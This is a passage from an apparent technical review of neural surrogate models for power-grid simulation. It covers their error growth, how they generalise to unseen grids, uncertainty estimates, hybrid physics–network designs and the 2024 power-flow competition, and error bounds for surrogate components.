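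Chen, Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Learnable Composition for Neural Operators*, show the effect in simulated air flow around a wing section that tilts back and forth. They trained several networks on slow tilting and tested them on faster tilting, feeding each prediction into the next. After 20 steps, the networks that process the whole flow at once no longer reproduced its details. The paper's method, which combines predictions for small regions, had an error 28% lower than the best of those networks, but its error also grew over the 20 steps. Infrastructure has different dynamics, so these rates of error growth do not apply to it.

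A power-flow surrogate may avoid some of this accumulation because each calculation starts from a new set of specified powers. But once a controller is in the loop, a wrong voltage can lead to a wrong action, which changes the next calculation.

The controller also determines which states the surrogate has to predict, so a new controller produces a different distribution of states from the one in the training data. A switching controller is an extreme case because its actions change the grid itself. Rivera and colleagues note that a single substation on the 118-node grid can have 65,000 configurations, whereas their benchmark varies the grid only by removing up to two lines or generators.

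Jolotia and Pareek tested whether training on outages carries over to other grid changes. After further training on the 118-node grid, GENCO's error rose by up to 5.5 times when they removed lines and by up to 20 times when they added one. Their proposed explanation uses the linear DC model, in which an outage can only weaken the grid's connections, so no mixture of outage cases resembles a grid with an extra line. A controller that closes a normally open line would create the same difficulty.

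The problem is worse if developers train the controller on the surrogate, or if the controller consults the surrogate before acting. Suppose that 20 switching options would all load a line to exactly 100%, and that the surrogate's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the surrogate will predict a loading of about 96% for the option that looks best. The controller chooses that option because the surrogate underestimates its loading, and repeated training would steer the controller towards more errors of this kind.

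### Grid foundation models

Developers hope to avoid some of these limits by training grid foundation models on many grids, so that a utility or tester can apply them to a new grid without more training. Puech and colleagues trained GENCO on 100 grids and then applied it to the 118-node grid. Its average mismatch was 11.07 MW, compared with 2.30 MW for a DC load flow. GENCO needed 1,000 solved cases from the new grid to do better than the DC calculation.

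Other developers have also had trouble with grids that were not in the training data. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) reports that training on several grids did not close the gap on an unseen 500-node grid. In *Hierarchical GNNs for power flow* (2026), networks were trained fairly briefly on three grids and tested on two unseen ones. None of them beat a simple reference based on node averages on either unseen grid.

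*A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) is the exception, reporting accurate power flows on unseen grids with up to 70,000 nodes. The evaluation covered 220 cases from four grids. The model includes four rounds of physics correction, so its accuracy may come as much from the equations as from the training data. According to Jolotia and Pareek, its developers have released only one part of the model, which makes an independent test difficult.

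Outsiders have tested GridSFM, an OPF model from Microsoft, more thoroughly. Its developers trained it on 54 grids. *GridSFM* (2026) reports that a conventional solver needs up to 7.6 times fewer iterations on a 2,000-node Texas grid when it starts from the model's prediction. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) tested the model on 500 scenarios for each of two synthetic grids, modelled on Texas and South Carolina. After further training on 100 Texas cases, the model's median generation cost was within 0.44% of the solver's, but 24% of these solutions overloaded a line, and the median mismatch at the worst node was 89 MW. On the South Carolina grid, every solution from every version of the model overloaded at least one line.

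The time savings were also modest. Starting the solver from the predictions of a version trained on 1,000 further cases made it 1.55 times as fast on South Carolina and 1.12 times as fast on Texas, though the Texas gain was not statistically significant. Starting from the ordinary DC solution made it 1.48 and 1.17 times as fast, respectively. The developers' figure is for iterations, so these solving times do not directly contradict it, but they better reflect what a user would save.

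Jolotia and Pareek report a more favourable result for GridSFM, whose errors on a 2,000-node grid stayed below those of a DC calculation up to the loading limit. But it kept returning solutions beyond that limit, where no solution exists. The error in generation cost is the wrong measure for testing a controller. After one line was added, that error stayed at 1.1% while violations of reactive-power limits at nearby generators rose from 23 to 482% of the generators' range.

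Similarity to the training grids does not reliably predict accuracy either. LUMINA, another OPF model, was 17 times less accurate than a DC calculation on an unseen grid whose size and four other properties were within the range of the model's training grids.

### Record-breaking weather

Surrogates have been tested on extremes more in weather forecasting, which matters here because weather is part of most grid scenarios. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared AI models that produce a range of possible outcomes with the ensemble of the European forecasting centre ECMWF. For heat extremes over land, the AI models were better in every region and at every lead time considered, and they missed fewer record-breaking events. Several earlier studies had found that physics-based models still predict such events better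 than AI models, but Wessel, Spuler and colleagues point out that those studies evaluated deterministic forecasts, which give a single value.

This is strong evidence against a general rule that learned models fail on extremes. It also fits the argument about averages, since a model that must give one value tends towards the middle of the possible outcomes. But record heat in one place may resemble heat in the training data from another place, so it may be closer to the training data than a grid loaded beyond its limit.

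The 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest had no close modern precedent. In *Extremes on Rewind*, Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) used a generative weather model to produce 1,000 sequences of 66 hours that all ended in the observed heat. The real heatwave built up rapidly, but every generated sequence began too warm, by up to 5.8°C, and stayed roughly steady. Sequences that instead started from the observed weather underestimated the daily rise in peak temperatures. They used an existing model that had not been tuned for this task, so better results may be possible. The speed of the build-up matters when testing a grid controller, because a sudden rise in demand strains it differently from a long hot spell.

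### What uncertainty estimates can detect

Jolotia and Pareek call the failures of grid foundation models silent because the models return one answer with no estimate of its error. The safeguard that takes the least computation is to put the predicted voltages back into the power-flow equations and calculate the residual, which doesn't require a known solution. A large residual proves that something is wrong, but a small one doesn't prove that the voltages are accurate. In the two-node example above, a 1% error in power changes the voltage about 30 times as much at the limit as at half load, so a small residual at the limit can accompany a large voltage error.

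A residual can also stay constant while the predictions get worse. LUMINA's inputs do not include line resistance or reactance, so its predictions did not change when Jolotia and Pareek lengthened 12 lines on the 118-node grid. Its mismatch stayed at 136 MW even as the true optimum moved further from LUMINA's recommended generator outputs.

An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting weights or on different samples of the data. The networks usually agree where the data determine the answer and often diverge where there are few data, so disagreement is a useful reason to send a case back to the full simulator. Agreement is weaker evidence that the networks are right, because networks that share training data and inputs can make the same mistakes. For example, lengthening a line would not change the output of any network in a LUMINA ensemble, even if the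 networks disagreed about the right generator outputs.

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval with a guarantee. The tester sets aside n solved cases that played no part in training, measures the surrogate's error on each, and sorts the errors by size. For an interval that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, the tester takes the error q at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and reports

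f(x) ± q

With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 10%, q is the 901st smallest error. If that error is 5 MW, every prediction gets an interval of plus or minus 5 MW. The guarantee holds however poor the network is, provided that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

A search for failures deliberately breaks the condition by changing the distribution of cases, and a controller that moves the plant into new states also breaks it. If the tester knows how much more likely each case is under the new distribution, weighting the calibration cases can correct the calibration, but only where such cases exist. If none are near voltage collapse, weighting can't correct the calibration there.

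Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, a 90% interval can miss the true value in every failure and still cover 90% of cases overall. The tester could calibrate on failures alone, but a finite 99% interval then requires at least 99 of them. At this failure rate, finding 99 by random sampling takes about 99,000 runs of the full simulator, almost as many as the plain Monte Carlo estimate the surrogate was meant to replace.

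## How can physics and a surrogate share one simulator?

A hybrid simulator splits the computation between physics equations and a surrogate, and the split determines which errors can reach the result. A bad prediction mostly just slows the simulation if a solver finishes every calculation the network starts, but it becomes part of the test if the network's output is the final answer. Researchers have tried five main designs. A network can supply the solver's first guess, the simulator can adjust predictions to obey conservation laws, a network can correct a simple physics model, a gate can call the full solver when the surrogate seems unreliable, or a network can replace a single slow component.

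### A first guess for the solver

Newton's method normally begins with a flat start, which sets every voltage to its nominal value and every angle to zero, or with the angles from a DC load flow. In the first-guess design, it begins instead with voltages and angles that a neural network predicts from the demand, the generation and the state of the lines.

The solver accepts only an answer that satisfies the exact power-flow equations. A poor guess can still stop the iteration from converging. It can also lead to the wrong answer, because the equations can have more than one solution. For the lossless line with a load at its end, a second solution has a minus sign in front of the inner root. At 80% of the limit, the voltage is 0.89 in normal operation and 0.45 in the second solution, and both have a mismatch of zero.

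Starting a physics solver from a surrogate's prediction often saves little time. *Scale-Adaptive Power Flow Analysis with Local Topology Slicing and Multi-Task Graph Learning* (2026) tested 20,000 cases with increased load on each of two grids. Starting from the neural network's prediction cut the running time of Newton's method by 16% on the first grid and 20% on the second. The network alone was 535 and 233 times as fast as Newton's method, so nearly all of its speed advantage was lost when the solver had to refine its prediction.

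On easy cases, a neural network's guess may not help the solver at all. For a 118-node grid, *WARP* (2026) reports 4 iterations from a flat start, an average of 4.6 from a neural guess and only 3 from a DC start, which comes from a simple linear calculation. Starting from the stored solution took 4.48 iterations. A start at the exact answer should need almost none, so the stored voltages probably solved a slightly different problem.

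A good starting guess helps more on heavily loaded grids. *Newton's Lantern* (Bose, Hilmarsson and Suri, 2026) analyses Newton's method near voltage collapse. Close to the solution, one Newton step turns an error e into roughly c e², where c depends on the direction of the error and grows as the grid approaches collapse. The iteration converges only if e is smaller than 1/c. With a starting error of 0.05 and a tolerance of one millionth, it takes three steps when c = 1 and six when c = 15. When c is above 20, the error grows at every step.

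Bose and colleagues confirmed on a 14-node grid that the direction of the error in the starting point matters. When they held the error's size at 0.05 and changed only its direction, the number of iterations changed. Squared error measures only size, so it is a poor training target here. Networks trained on stable cases gave starting points from which Newton's method diverged near collapse. Further training on near-collapse cases helped, but reinforcement learning that rewarded a low iteration count worked best. On grids with 118, 500 and 2,000 nodes, reinforcement learning was the only method tested that converged in every case.

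*Data driven approach towards more efficient Newton-Raphson power flow calculation* (2025) reports an even starker contrast on distribution grids, the local networks that supply homes and businesses. Newton's method converged in all 100 test cases from a neural network's guess and in none from a "zero" start. But the zero start set both voltages and angles to zero, whereas the usual flat start sets voltages to their nominal value. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the neural network would improve on normal practice.

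### Projection onto conservation laws

When no solver finishes the calculation, the simulator can still force the predictions to obey known laws. The power balance at each node, for example, is a linear condition on the flows. All such conditions together can take the form Ay = b, where y holds the flows and b holds the power that each node feeds in or takes out. If the network predicts ŷ, projection finds the closest set of flows that meets the conditions:

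ỹ = ŷ − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Aŷ − b)

Suppose 100 MW enters a node and leaves on three lines, and the neural network predicts flows of 50, 30 and 26 MW on those lines. The total is 6 MW too high, so projection subtracts 2 MW from each prediction, giving 48, 28 and 24 MW.

The balance is now exact, but the individual flows may still be wrong. If the true flows are 50, 30 and 20 MW, the network predicted two of them correctly, and projection made both wrong by 2 MW. The sum of squared errors still fell from 36 to 24, and projection can never increase that sum if the true flows meet the same conditions. But if the first line has a limit of 49 MW, projection has hidden an overload by lowering the predicted flow from 50 to 48 MW.

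The formula also works only for linear laws. The heat lost in a line grows with the square of the current, so developers have to enforce that relationship another way, usually with a penalty during training.

### Correcting a simple model

A network can also learn only what a simple physics model gets wrong:

y = y_simple(x) + g(x)

On the 1,000 MW line from the power-flow example, the DC angle at 500 MW is only 0.024 radians too small. The neural network supplies that difference, so a 10% error in its output changes the total by less than 0.5%. At 1,000 MW, the DC angle is 1.0 and the true angle is 1.571, so the correction is 24 times as large, and training data are usually scarce in this region. At 1,100 MW no solution exists, but adding the correction to the DC angle still produces an angle. The simple model still solves its equations exactly, but the corrected answer may not satisfy any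 physical law.

A coarse solver advances the simulation by one time step, a neural network corrects the result, and the corrected state goes into the next step. Srikishan, O'Malley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-Agnostic Knowledge Guided Correction for Improved Neural Surrogate Rollout* that developers usually train such a network through the solver. This requires derivatives of the solver's output with respect to its input, which most existing simulators don't provide.

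### The 2024 power-flow competition

The French research institute IRT SystemX and RTE compared several hybrid designs in a competition that ran from April to September 2024. The scoring used the Learning Industrial Physical Simulation benchmark, which Leyli Abadi, Marot and colleagues (2022) introduced in *LIPS* with power-grid and pneumatic test problems. The benchmark measures a surrogate's accuracy, compliance with physical laws, performance on unfamiliar cases and readiness for industrial use, which in the competition meant speed. No model in the 2022 study did well on every criterion.

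The competition described by Leyli-abadi and colleagues used a grid with 118 substations and 186 lines, with wind and solar making up 30% of the energy mix. Each entry had to predict the current, active power and voltage at both ends of every line from the demand, the generation and the state of the switches. The 300,000 training cases had at most one line out, plus up to two switching changes at three of the substations. The ordinary test had 100,000 cases with one line out, and the out-of-distribution test had 200,000 cases with two lines out in the same region, so that their effects would interact.

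Eight physics checks accompanied the accuracy measures. Currents, voltages and line losses must not be negative, a disconnected line must carry no power, and total losses must lie between 0.5 and 4% of generation. Energy must balance over the whole grid and at every node, and the losses must agree with the currents. None of these checks directly tests how power divides between parallel routes, so a prediction could show too much power on one route and too little on another and still balance at every node.

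Each of the two tests counted for 30% of the score, and speed counted for 40%. Within each test, accuracy had about twice the weight of physics. Each measure earned zero, one or two points, so an average current error below 2% earned full marks and one between 2 and 5% earned half. For a speed-up of s, the speed component was

40 × [1 − exp(−(s/18.8)¹·⁷)]

This formula makes it possible to separate the points for speed from the rest.

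| Method | Speed-up | Total score | Points for speed (of 40) | Points for accuracy and physics (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain physics solver | 1× | 60.2 | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Faster physics solver | 3.77× | 62.5 | 2.5 | 60.0 |
| Fully connected network | 15.45× | 33.5 | 20.5 | 13.0 |
| Winner, Arizona State University | 7.87× | 64.2 | 8.2 | 56.0 |
| Second, Xi'an Jiaotong University | 9.69× | 57.9 | 11.1 | 46.8 |
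| Third, University of Toronto | 12.42× | 41.2 | 15.6 | 25.6 |

The winning entry was an iterative physics solver that runs on graphics processors and starts from a neural network's prediction of the voltage angles. It stores one matrix for the basic grid and, for each case, only the few entries that an outage or switching change alters, so it can solve many cases in parallel.

It beat the faster conventional solver by only 1.7 points. Under the same formula, an exact solver with a speed-up of about 5.2× would have matched it. The published results also do not show how much of the speed-up came from the network and how much from the graphics processor. Given the iteration counts in *WARP* for a 118-node grid, the graphics processor may well account for most of it.

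The second entry used a network with penalties for breaking physical laws, then projected its predictions so that they satisfied the conservation law at each node. It also set the flow on disconnected lines to zero, but did worse than the winner when those lines were checked for zero flow. One possible reason is that the projection came last, and it can put some flow back on a disconnected line if the formula still includes that line. The third entry was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with no physical constraints.

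The designs differed more clearly on the test with two lines out than in their total scores. On the competition's public leaderboard, the winner kept full marks for accuracy on this test, while the second entry dropped from full marks to about five-sixths and the third from two-thirds to one-third. The winning entry's solver calculates the effect of a second outage from the equations, whereas the other two entries rely on what their networks learned from single outages.

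Because speed counted for 40% of the score, one entry came third on the public leaderboard with full marks for speed and none for accuracy. The organisers disqualified it. A tester choosing a simulator would do better to set a minimum accuracy first and then compare the speeds of the methods that reach it.

### What the speed-ups compare

Every entry ran on one Nvidia A6000 or A40 graphics processor and ten processor threads, so the comparison between entries was fair, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues do not say what hardware the physics solver used. The solver, LightSim2grid, runs on ordinary processors, so the speed-ups probably compare a graphics processor with one or more processor threads. If the solver used one thread, spreading the independent cases over all ten could have made it up to ten times as fast, enough to erase the winner's 7.87× advantage.

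Hunkemöller, Westerbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian* that published speed-ups for power flow on graphics processors differ by a factor of nearly 100, largely because of the choice of conventional baseline. Their solver runs on a graphics processor and contains no neural network. It inverts the Jacobian of the intact grid once and reuses the inverse for every outage. Each outage then needs only a small correction, which involves inverting a four-by-four matrix. An iterative method accounts for the changed voltages.

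On transmission-scale grids, this solver took about as long per outage as an optimised solver running on 80 processor cores. Surrogate developers could use a solver like this as their baseline, since it needs no training data and keeps the full equations.

The competition's configuration file specifies batches of 59,000 cases, and graphics processors perform best on large batches. A closed-loop test of one simulated day can't supply such a batch, because each decision depends on the state the previous one produced. The tester would have to run thousands of separate days in parallel to approach the published speeds.

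### What each constraint adds

Leyli-abadi, Marot and Picault (2025), in *Study Design and Demystification of Physics Informed Neural Networks*, followed the competition with a simpler experiment. They used grids of 14 and 36 nodes and the linear DC equations, trained on 100,000 cases with at most one line out, and again tested with one and two lines out. They compared a plain network, a network with a penalty for power imbalance, a pure physics iteration, and a network whose prediction goes through about half as many physics iterations. These are the results for the 36-node grid, where the angle error is the mean absolute error:

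| Method | Angle error, one line out | Angle error, two lines out | Node-balance violations, one / two lines out | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% / 50% | 8× |
| Network with penalty | 0.7 | 0.9 | 45% / 47% | 8× |
| Network guess, half the iterations | 0.04 | 0.06 | 20% / 26% | 4× |
| Physics iterations only | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0% / 0% | 1× |

The penalty made violations slightly rarer but increased the angle error sevenfold in the ordinary test. According to the study's conclusion, physical knowledge improved most criteria, whether developers added it as a penalty or as part of the calculation. These figures support that conclusion only for knowledge added as part of the calculation.

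Each physics iteration helps by setting each node's angle to the value that would balance the node, given its neighbours' current angles. The effect of a change travels only one line further with each iteration. A flat start needed about 100 iterations on the 14-node grid and 350 on the 36-node grid. A neural guess reduces the number needed because it provides a rough solution for the whole grid at once. However, stopping before convergence loses the guarantee that a fully converged solver provides. On the smaller grid, violations rose from 1% with one line out to 13% with two, so a fixed number of iterations that is nearly enough for familiar cases may be too small for unfamiliar ones.

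### Gates that call the full solver

A gate switches between the surrogate and the full solver while the simulation runs. The physics is exact where the solver runs, but the surrogate's errors go uncorrected everywhere else. The simulator's accuracy therefore depends on whether the gate sends the solver the cases that the surrogate would get wrong.

Srikishan and colleagues trained such a gate, called HyPER, with RL. At each step of a fluid simulation, the gate reads the current state and selects either the surrogate or the solver. Its reward falls when the prediction error rises or when the share of solver calls moves away from a target, set to 30% in this test. Over 200 test flows of 20 steps each, HyPER's cumulative squared error averaged 0.164, compared with 0.312 for a network of the same type used alone. A gate that called the solver equally often but at random steps averaged 0.186.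 Most of the improvement came from using the solver for some steps, and choosing those steps with the trained gate instead of at random reduced the error by a further 12%.

Choosing the steps mattered more when conditions changed abruptly. In one experiment, fluid could escape through the top of the simulated box for a few steps. HyPER's error was 0.527, compared with 0.865 for the random gate. But HyPER's gate had trained on 400 flows with the same change, and a tester looking for unknown failures has no such examples.

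When HyPER calls the solver, the solver continues from the surrogate's latest state, including any errors in it. This may do little harm in fluid simulations, since many fluids smooth out small disturbances. But if the surrogate has missed a trip on a grid, the solver will simulate the grid with the wrong equipment connected.

Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, avoid this by giving the solver the whole trajectory from its starting state. Their surrogate f can predict the state s after different lengths of time. The gate compares one prediction over a time T with two successive predictions over half that time:

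ê = ‖f(s, T) − f(f(s, T/2), T/2)‖

The two must agree in the real system, so a large difference shows that the surrogate is wrong somewhere. A small difference is much weaker evidence that the surrogate is right, because a network that always returned its input unchanged would produce no difference at all.

Lakshmanan and Chopra tested the gate on a chemical reaction with moving fronts, a gas flow with shocks, and a ball bouncing inside a box. Giving the solver the 25% of trajectories with the largest disagreement reduced the average error by 43 to 52%. Giving it a random 25% would have reduced the error by 25%, because the study counts the solver's error as zero.

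Adding the gate removes most of the surrogate's speed advantage. On the same processor as the solver, the surrogate alone was 72 times as fast for the chemical reaction and 26 times as fast for the gas, but with the gate the speed-up was only about 3×. If all cases take equally long to solve and the solver handles a quarter of them, it still takes a quarter of its original time, so even an infinitely fast surrogate could not raise the speed-up above 4×. By the same reasoning, HyPER's speed-up is limited to about 3.3× because it calls the solver at 30% of the steps. Lakshmanan and Chopra also report speed-ups of 734× and 186× for the ungated surrogate on a graphics processor, but they warn that the solver was running one case at a time on an ordinary processor.

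The gate failed in one test with the ball, where gravity and the bounciness of the walls were far outside the training range. It ranked the trajectories by error slightly worse than chance. Lakshmanan and Chopra attribute this to miscounted collisions with the walls. A grid surrogate could fail in the same way with data centres that disconnect after a third voltage dip. If the long prediction and the two short ones miss the same dip, they will match, and the gate will keep the wrong result.

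Other gates use the residual of the physics equations. *ANCHOR* (2025) calls the solver when an error estimate based on the residual grows too large. This kept the error within 5% in a one-dimensional flow problem, but computing the residual added considerable time in two dimensions. The residual also predicts voltage error poorly near voltage collapse, and *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (2026) finds the same problem in other ill-conditioned systems.

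None of these gates has been shown to work for rare grid failures. A tester needs to know how many failures the gate leaves to the surrogate and the surrogate then misses, so average error is the wrong measure for that purpose. Each missed failure makes the estimated failure probability too low.

### Replacing one component

The surrogate can also take over a much smaller part of the work. In an EMT simulation of an area with many solar plants, for example, the inverters' control software may take most of the computing time. A surrogate inverter exchanges interface variables with the grid solver, receiving the voltage at its terminals and returning a current. The solver uses this current in the circuit equations to calculate the voltages for the next step.

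The circuit equations stay exact at every step, and so do the physics models of the remaining lines, transformers and relays. Unlike a network that predicts the state of the whole grid, the surrogate doesn't need retraining when the tester changes the grid, as long as the voltages at its terminals stay within the range it was trained on.

The parts that remain in the physics model limit the speed-up. If the component takes a fraction f of the computing time and the surrogate is s times as fast, the whole simulation becomes faster by a factor of

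1/(1 − f + f/s)

With f = 80% and s = 100, the factor is 4.8, and it can never exceed 5.

A related method, universal differential equations, uses a neural network for one unknown part of the governing equations and a solver for the rest. Srikishan and colleagues note that training can be slow or settle on a trivial solution when data are scarce and the system mixes very fast and very slow changes. Inverters connected to a large grid are such a system.

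A simulation with exact circuit equations can still give wrong results if one of its components is wrong. For example, if the surrogate inverter stays connected when the real one would trip, the solver will satisfy the circuit equations using the wrong current. The error also feeds back, because a wrong current changes the voltage that the surrogate receives at the next step. That voltage may bring the current back towards its correct value, or it may put the surrogate in conditions that its training data didn't cover. Measuring the surrogate's error in isolation isn't enough to predict which will happen, because the outcome also depends on the grid around it.

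## When is a surrogate accurate enough to sit inside a simulator?

A surrogate component's error matters to a tester only if it changes the rest of the simulation, and the same error can disturb one grid more than another. *Verification and Validation of Physics-Informed Surrogate Component Models for Dynamic Power-System Simulation* (Ellinas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) derives an error limit that accounts for the surrounding grid. The surrogates replace synchronous machines, the type of generator in most conventional power stations, while the simulator keeps its original equations for everything else.

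### Residual, state error and interface error

Take a generator whose state x, such as its rotor angle and speed, follows the equation dx/dt = f(x, u), where u stands for its inputs. The surrogate predicts the state at a later time directly, and x̂ is its prediction. "Error" can then mean three things, where the bars ‖ ‖ denote the size of a vector:

- The equation residual, ‖dx̂/dt − f(x̂, u)‖, is the amount by which the predicted curve violates the generator's equation at one instant. A physics-informed loss penalises it during training.
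- The state error, ‖x̂ − x‖, is the distance from the state that an accurate solver would calculate.
- The interface error, ‖ẑ − z‖, is the error in the interface variables z, here the current that the generator feeds into the grid.

As in power flow, a small residual doesn't guarantee a small state error, which also depends on what the equation does to a small mistake. *Improved Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) gives a formula for the simple equation dx/dt = −λx + input. If the starting state is right and the residual never exceeds r, the state error after time t is at most

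r (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

With r = 0.01 and a ten-second run, the limit is 0.01 for λ = 1, where old errors die out. It is 0.1 for λ = 0, where errors add up, and 2.9 for λ = −0.5, where they grow.

The formula also needs the largest residual at any time, but training checks the residual only at selected points. *Transferability of Learned States in Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) constructs a wrong solution with zero residual at every checked point by adding a wave that crosses zero at each of them. Its error is as large as the true solution. In another example from the paper, the overall residual is less than a billionth of the equation's input, yet the error is 100% because the equation is very close to having no unique solution. The power flow equations have the same problem near voltage collapse, so a small residual doesn't guarantee a small error there either.

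Software can prove a limit on the residual over a whole region. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* and used the result to prove a limit on the solution error. For a smooth two-dimensional problem, the limit was 0.0040 and the actual error was 0.0018. For an oscillator with both fast and slow phases, the actual error was 0.0012, but the limit for one of the two states was 0.23, about 190 times as high, even though the network had only two layers of ten neurons. A tester who relied on a limit this loose could reject an accurate surrogate.

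In the tests by Ellinas and colleagues, the residual of a six-state generator surrogate rose in short bursts around rapid changes, and the state error accumulated into a visible drift. The largest interface mismatch was in one component of the current. The simulator obtains this component by rotating the current through an angle that depends on the rotor, so an error in the rotor angle also rotates the current. At rated current, an angle error of 0.064 radians (less than four degrees) changes the current by about 6.4% of its rated value, even though its magnitude is still correct. *Modal-Augmented Chebyshev Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Power Systems* (2026) reports an angle error of this size for an ordinary physics-informed network on its worst trajectory. The network's relative error ranged from 0.08% on its best trajectory to 3.70% on its worst.

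### The acceptance bound

Ellinas and colleagues compare two runs of the same simulator, one with the reference component and one with the surrogate. Both runs start from the same state and receive the same inputs. From here on, x stands for all the states that evolve over time, such as rotor angles and speeds. The vector y holds the variables that the grid equations fix at each instant, such as node voltages. The tester chooses Δ, the largest acceptable sum of the errors in x and y after a run of length T. The theorem guarantees that the sum stays within Δ if the interface error never exceeds

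εₘₐₓ = Δ / [(1 + Kyx) Ly Kyz Φ + Kyz]

with Φ = (e^(αT) − 1)/α and α = μ + Ly Kyx. If α is zero, Φ equals T. The other constants are upper limits over the operating region:

- Kyz is the voltage error that one unit of interface error causes.
- Kyx is the voltage error that one unit of state error causes.
- Ly is the change in the states' rate of change for each unit of voltage error.
- μ is the rate at which a state error grows by itself. It is negative if such errors shrink.

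The denominator accounts for the errors that an interface error causes in the simulator. An interface error of ε immediately shifts the voltages by up to Kyz ε, which gives the last term. The wrong voltages then add error to the states at a rate of up to Ly Kyz ε. This state error grows at the rate μ, and it also disturbs the voltages, which adds Ly Kyx to the growth rate. Over the whole run, the state error can therefore reach Ly Kyz Φ ε. The factor 1 + Kyx includes both this error and the further voltage error it causes.

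Suppose that Kyz = 0.3, Kyx = 0.5, Ly = 1, μ = 0 and Δ = 0.05. Then α = 0.5. For a one-second run, Φ is 1.30 and the denominator is 1.5 × 1 × 0.3 × 1.30 + 0.3 = 0.88, so the largest allowed interface error for the surrogate is 0.057. For a five-second run, Φ is 22.4 and the allowed error falls to 0.0048. If the current is expressed as a fraction of its rated value, that is less than half a percent of the rated value. The table also includes longer runs and a case in which state errors shrink quickly.

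| Length of run | Allowed interface error, μ = 0 | Allowed interface error, μ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.057 | 0.076 |
| 5 seconds | 0.0048 | 0.044 |
| 10 seconds | 0.00038 | 0.042 |
| 60 seconds | 0.000000000000005 | 0.042 |

If μ = 0, a surrogate would need almost the full precision of ordinary computer arithmetic to be accurate enough for a one-minute run, whereas at μ = −1 the length of the run hardly matters. A negative μ is hard to get for generators because one of their equations, dθ/dt = ω, does nothing to shrink an error in the angle θ. If the tester uses the usual measure of error, the square root of the summed squares, μ can't be negative for any system that contains this equation. A measure that also includes the product of the angle and speed errors can sometimes make μ negative.

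The bound is a sufficient condition, so a surrogate whose error exceeds it may still be accurate enough. The bound assumes that the error always points in the most harmful direction, but real errors may not. *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (2026) finds that the direction of an error, as well as its size, also matters for power-flow surrogates.

Some of the theorem's conditions are hard to meet in practice. Both runs must start from the same state, but *Acceleration of Power System Dynamic Simulations* (2024) explains that if a surrogate doesn't match the initial voltage and current, the other devices compensate and the run begins from a different state. The constants must also hold throughout the operating region. But no finite constant describes a relay that disconnects a line when the voltage crosses a threshold, because an arbitrarily small voltage error can decide whether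 it trips. The bound therefore holds only until the first point where a relay might trip in one simulation but not the other.

A less obvious gap is that the proof leaves out one source of error in the surrogate's own state. It assumes that every state follows the original equations and that the surrogate's error enters only through the interface. This is true of the other generators, but the surrogate departs from its equation by the residual. A strict bound on its state error would need an extra term for that residual.

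### The same error in two grids

Ellinas and colleagues tested how the grid affects a single generator. A line connects the generator to a grid so large that its voltage stays constant, and in this set-up Kyz is roughly the line's reactance. A high reactance makes the connection weak, so an error in the current has a larger effect on the generator's voltage. They simulated eight seconds in which the generator's mechanical power rose from 0.70 to 0.78 of the rated value, and added a known error to the current between 1.2 and 3.0 seconds. They did not use a learned surrogate, because its training errors would have obscured the result.

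The largest interface error was 0.020 in both grids, but the largest deviation in states and voltage was 0.0078 in the strong grid and 0.0180 in the weak one, or 2.3 times as much. A tester who allowed deviations of up to 0.01 would accept this component only in the strong grid.

Ellinas and colleagues scaled up the added disturbance in the weaker grid to keep the interface error constant across the comparison. A surrogate that introduced the same disturbance in both grids would probably show a smaller contrast. The experiment confirms the trend in the theorem, but it can't show how a trained network would behave.

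An older study, *Feasibility Study of Neural ODE and DAE Modules* (2021), put trained neural models of individual components into a grid simulator and ran 800 new scenarios. The grid lost stability in 102 of them. In those cases, the study compared the simulations only up to the loss of stability and recorded how much its timing shifted. This is a reasonable test if loss of stability is the failure event, but it gives no information about how the failure spreads afterwards.

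An example from astrophysics shows more clearly that a good stand-alone score can mislead. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (Thümmler and Kuroda, 2026) simulated a collapsing star, using a neural network to calculate the exchange between neutrinos and matter. A network that explained 98% of the variation in one of its main outputs crashed the simulation within two steps. The cause was another output, the energy, which the code also uses to calculate the density. A 5% energy error made the density fall by a factor of about 100 within one or two steps, which means that the theorem's Kyz was very large.

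Thümmler and Kuroda solved this problem by having the network predict entropy instead. The code then calculated the energy from the entropy using its own physics, and the simulation lasted 102 steps. Designers of grid surrogates can also choose which variables the surrogate exchanges with the simulator, and choosing ones to which the grid is less sensitive may help more than further training.

The stand-alone error didn't help to choose between networks either. Across 14 networks, those with larger errors tended to last longer in the simulation. This was because the networks formed two groups with different training data, and once Thümmler and Kuroda allowed for the group, the correlation between error and how long a network lasted almost vanished. The random seed used in training also had a large effect, with five otherwise identical copies of one improved design lasting between 666 and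 1,862 steps. A run can also finish with wrong results. One that used a gate to call the exact solver never crashed, but its density was 19.9% too low after 6,000 steps.

Conditions in a collapsing star are harsher than in most grids, so these survival times do not apply to grids, but the method does. A tester should compare surrogates inside the simulator where they will be used, and train each design several times before ranking it.

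### Searching for the worst error

The theorem requires the largest interface error anywhere in the operating region, which an average over random cases can't provide. Ellinas and colleagues therefore define a box of permitted starting states and disturbances, and search it for the point where the surrogate and the reference solver disagree most.

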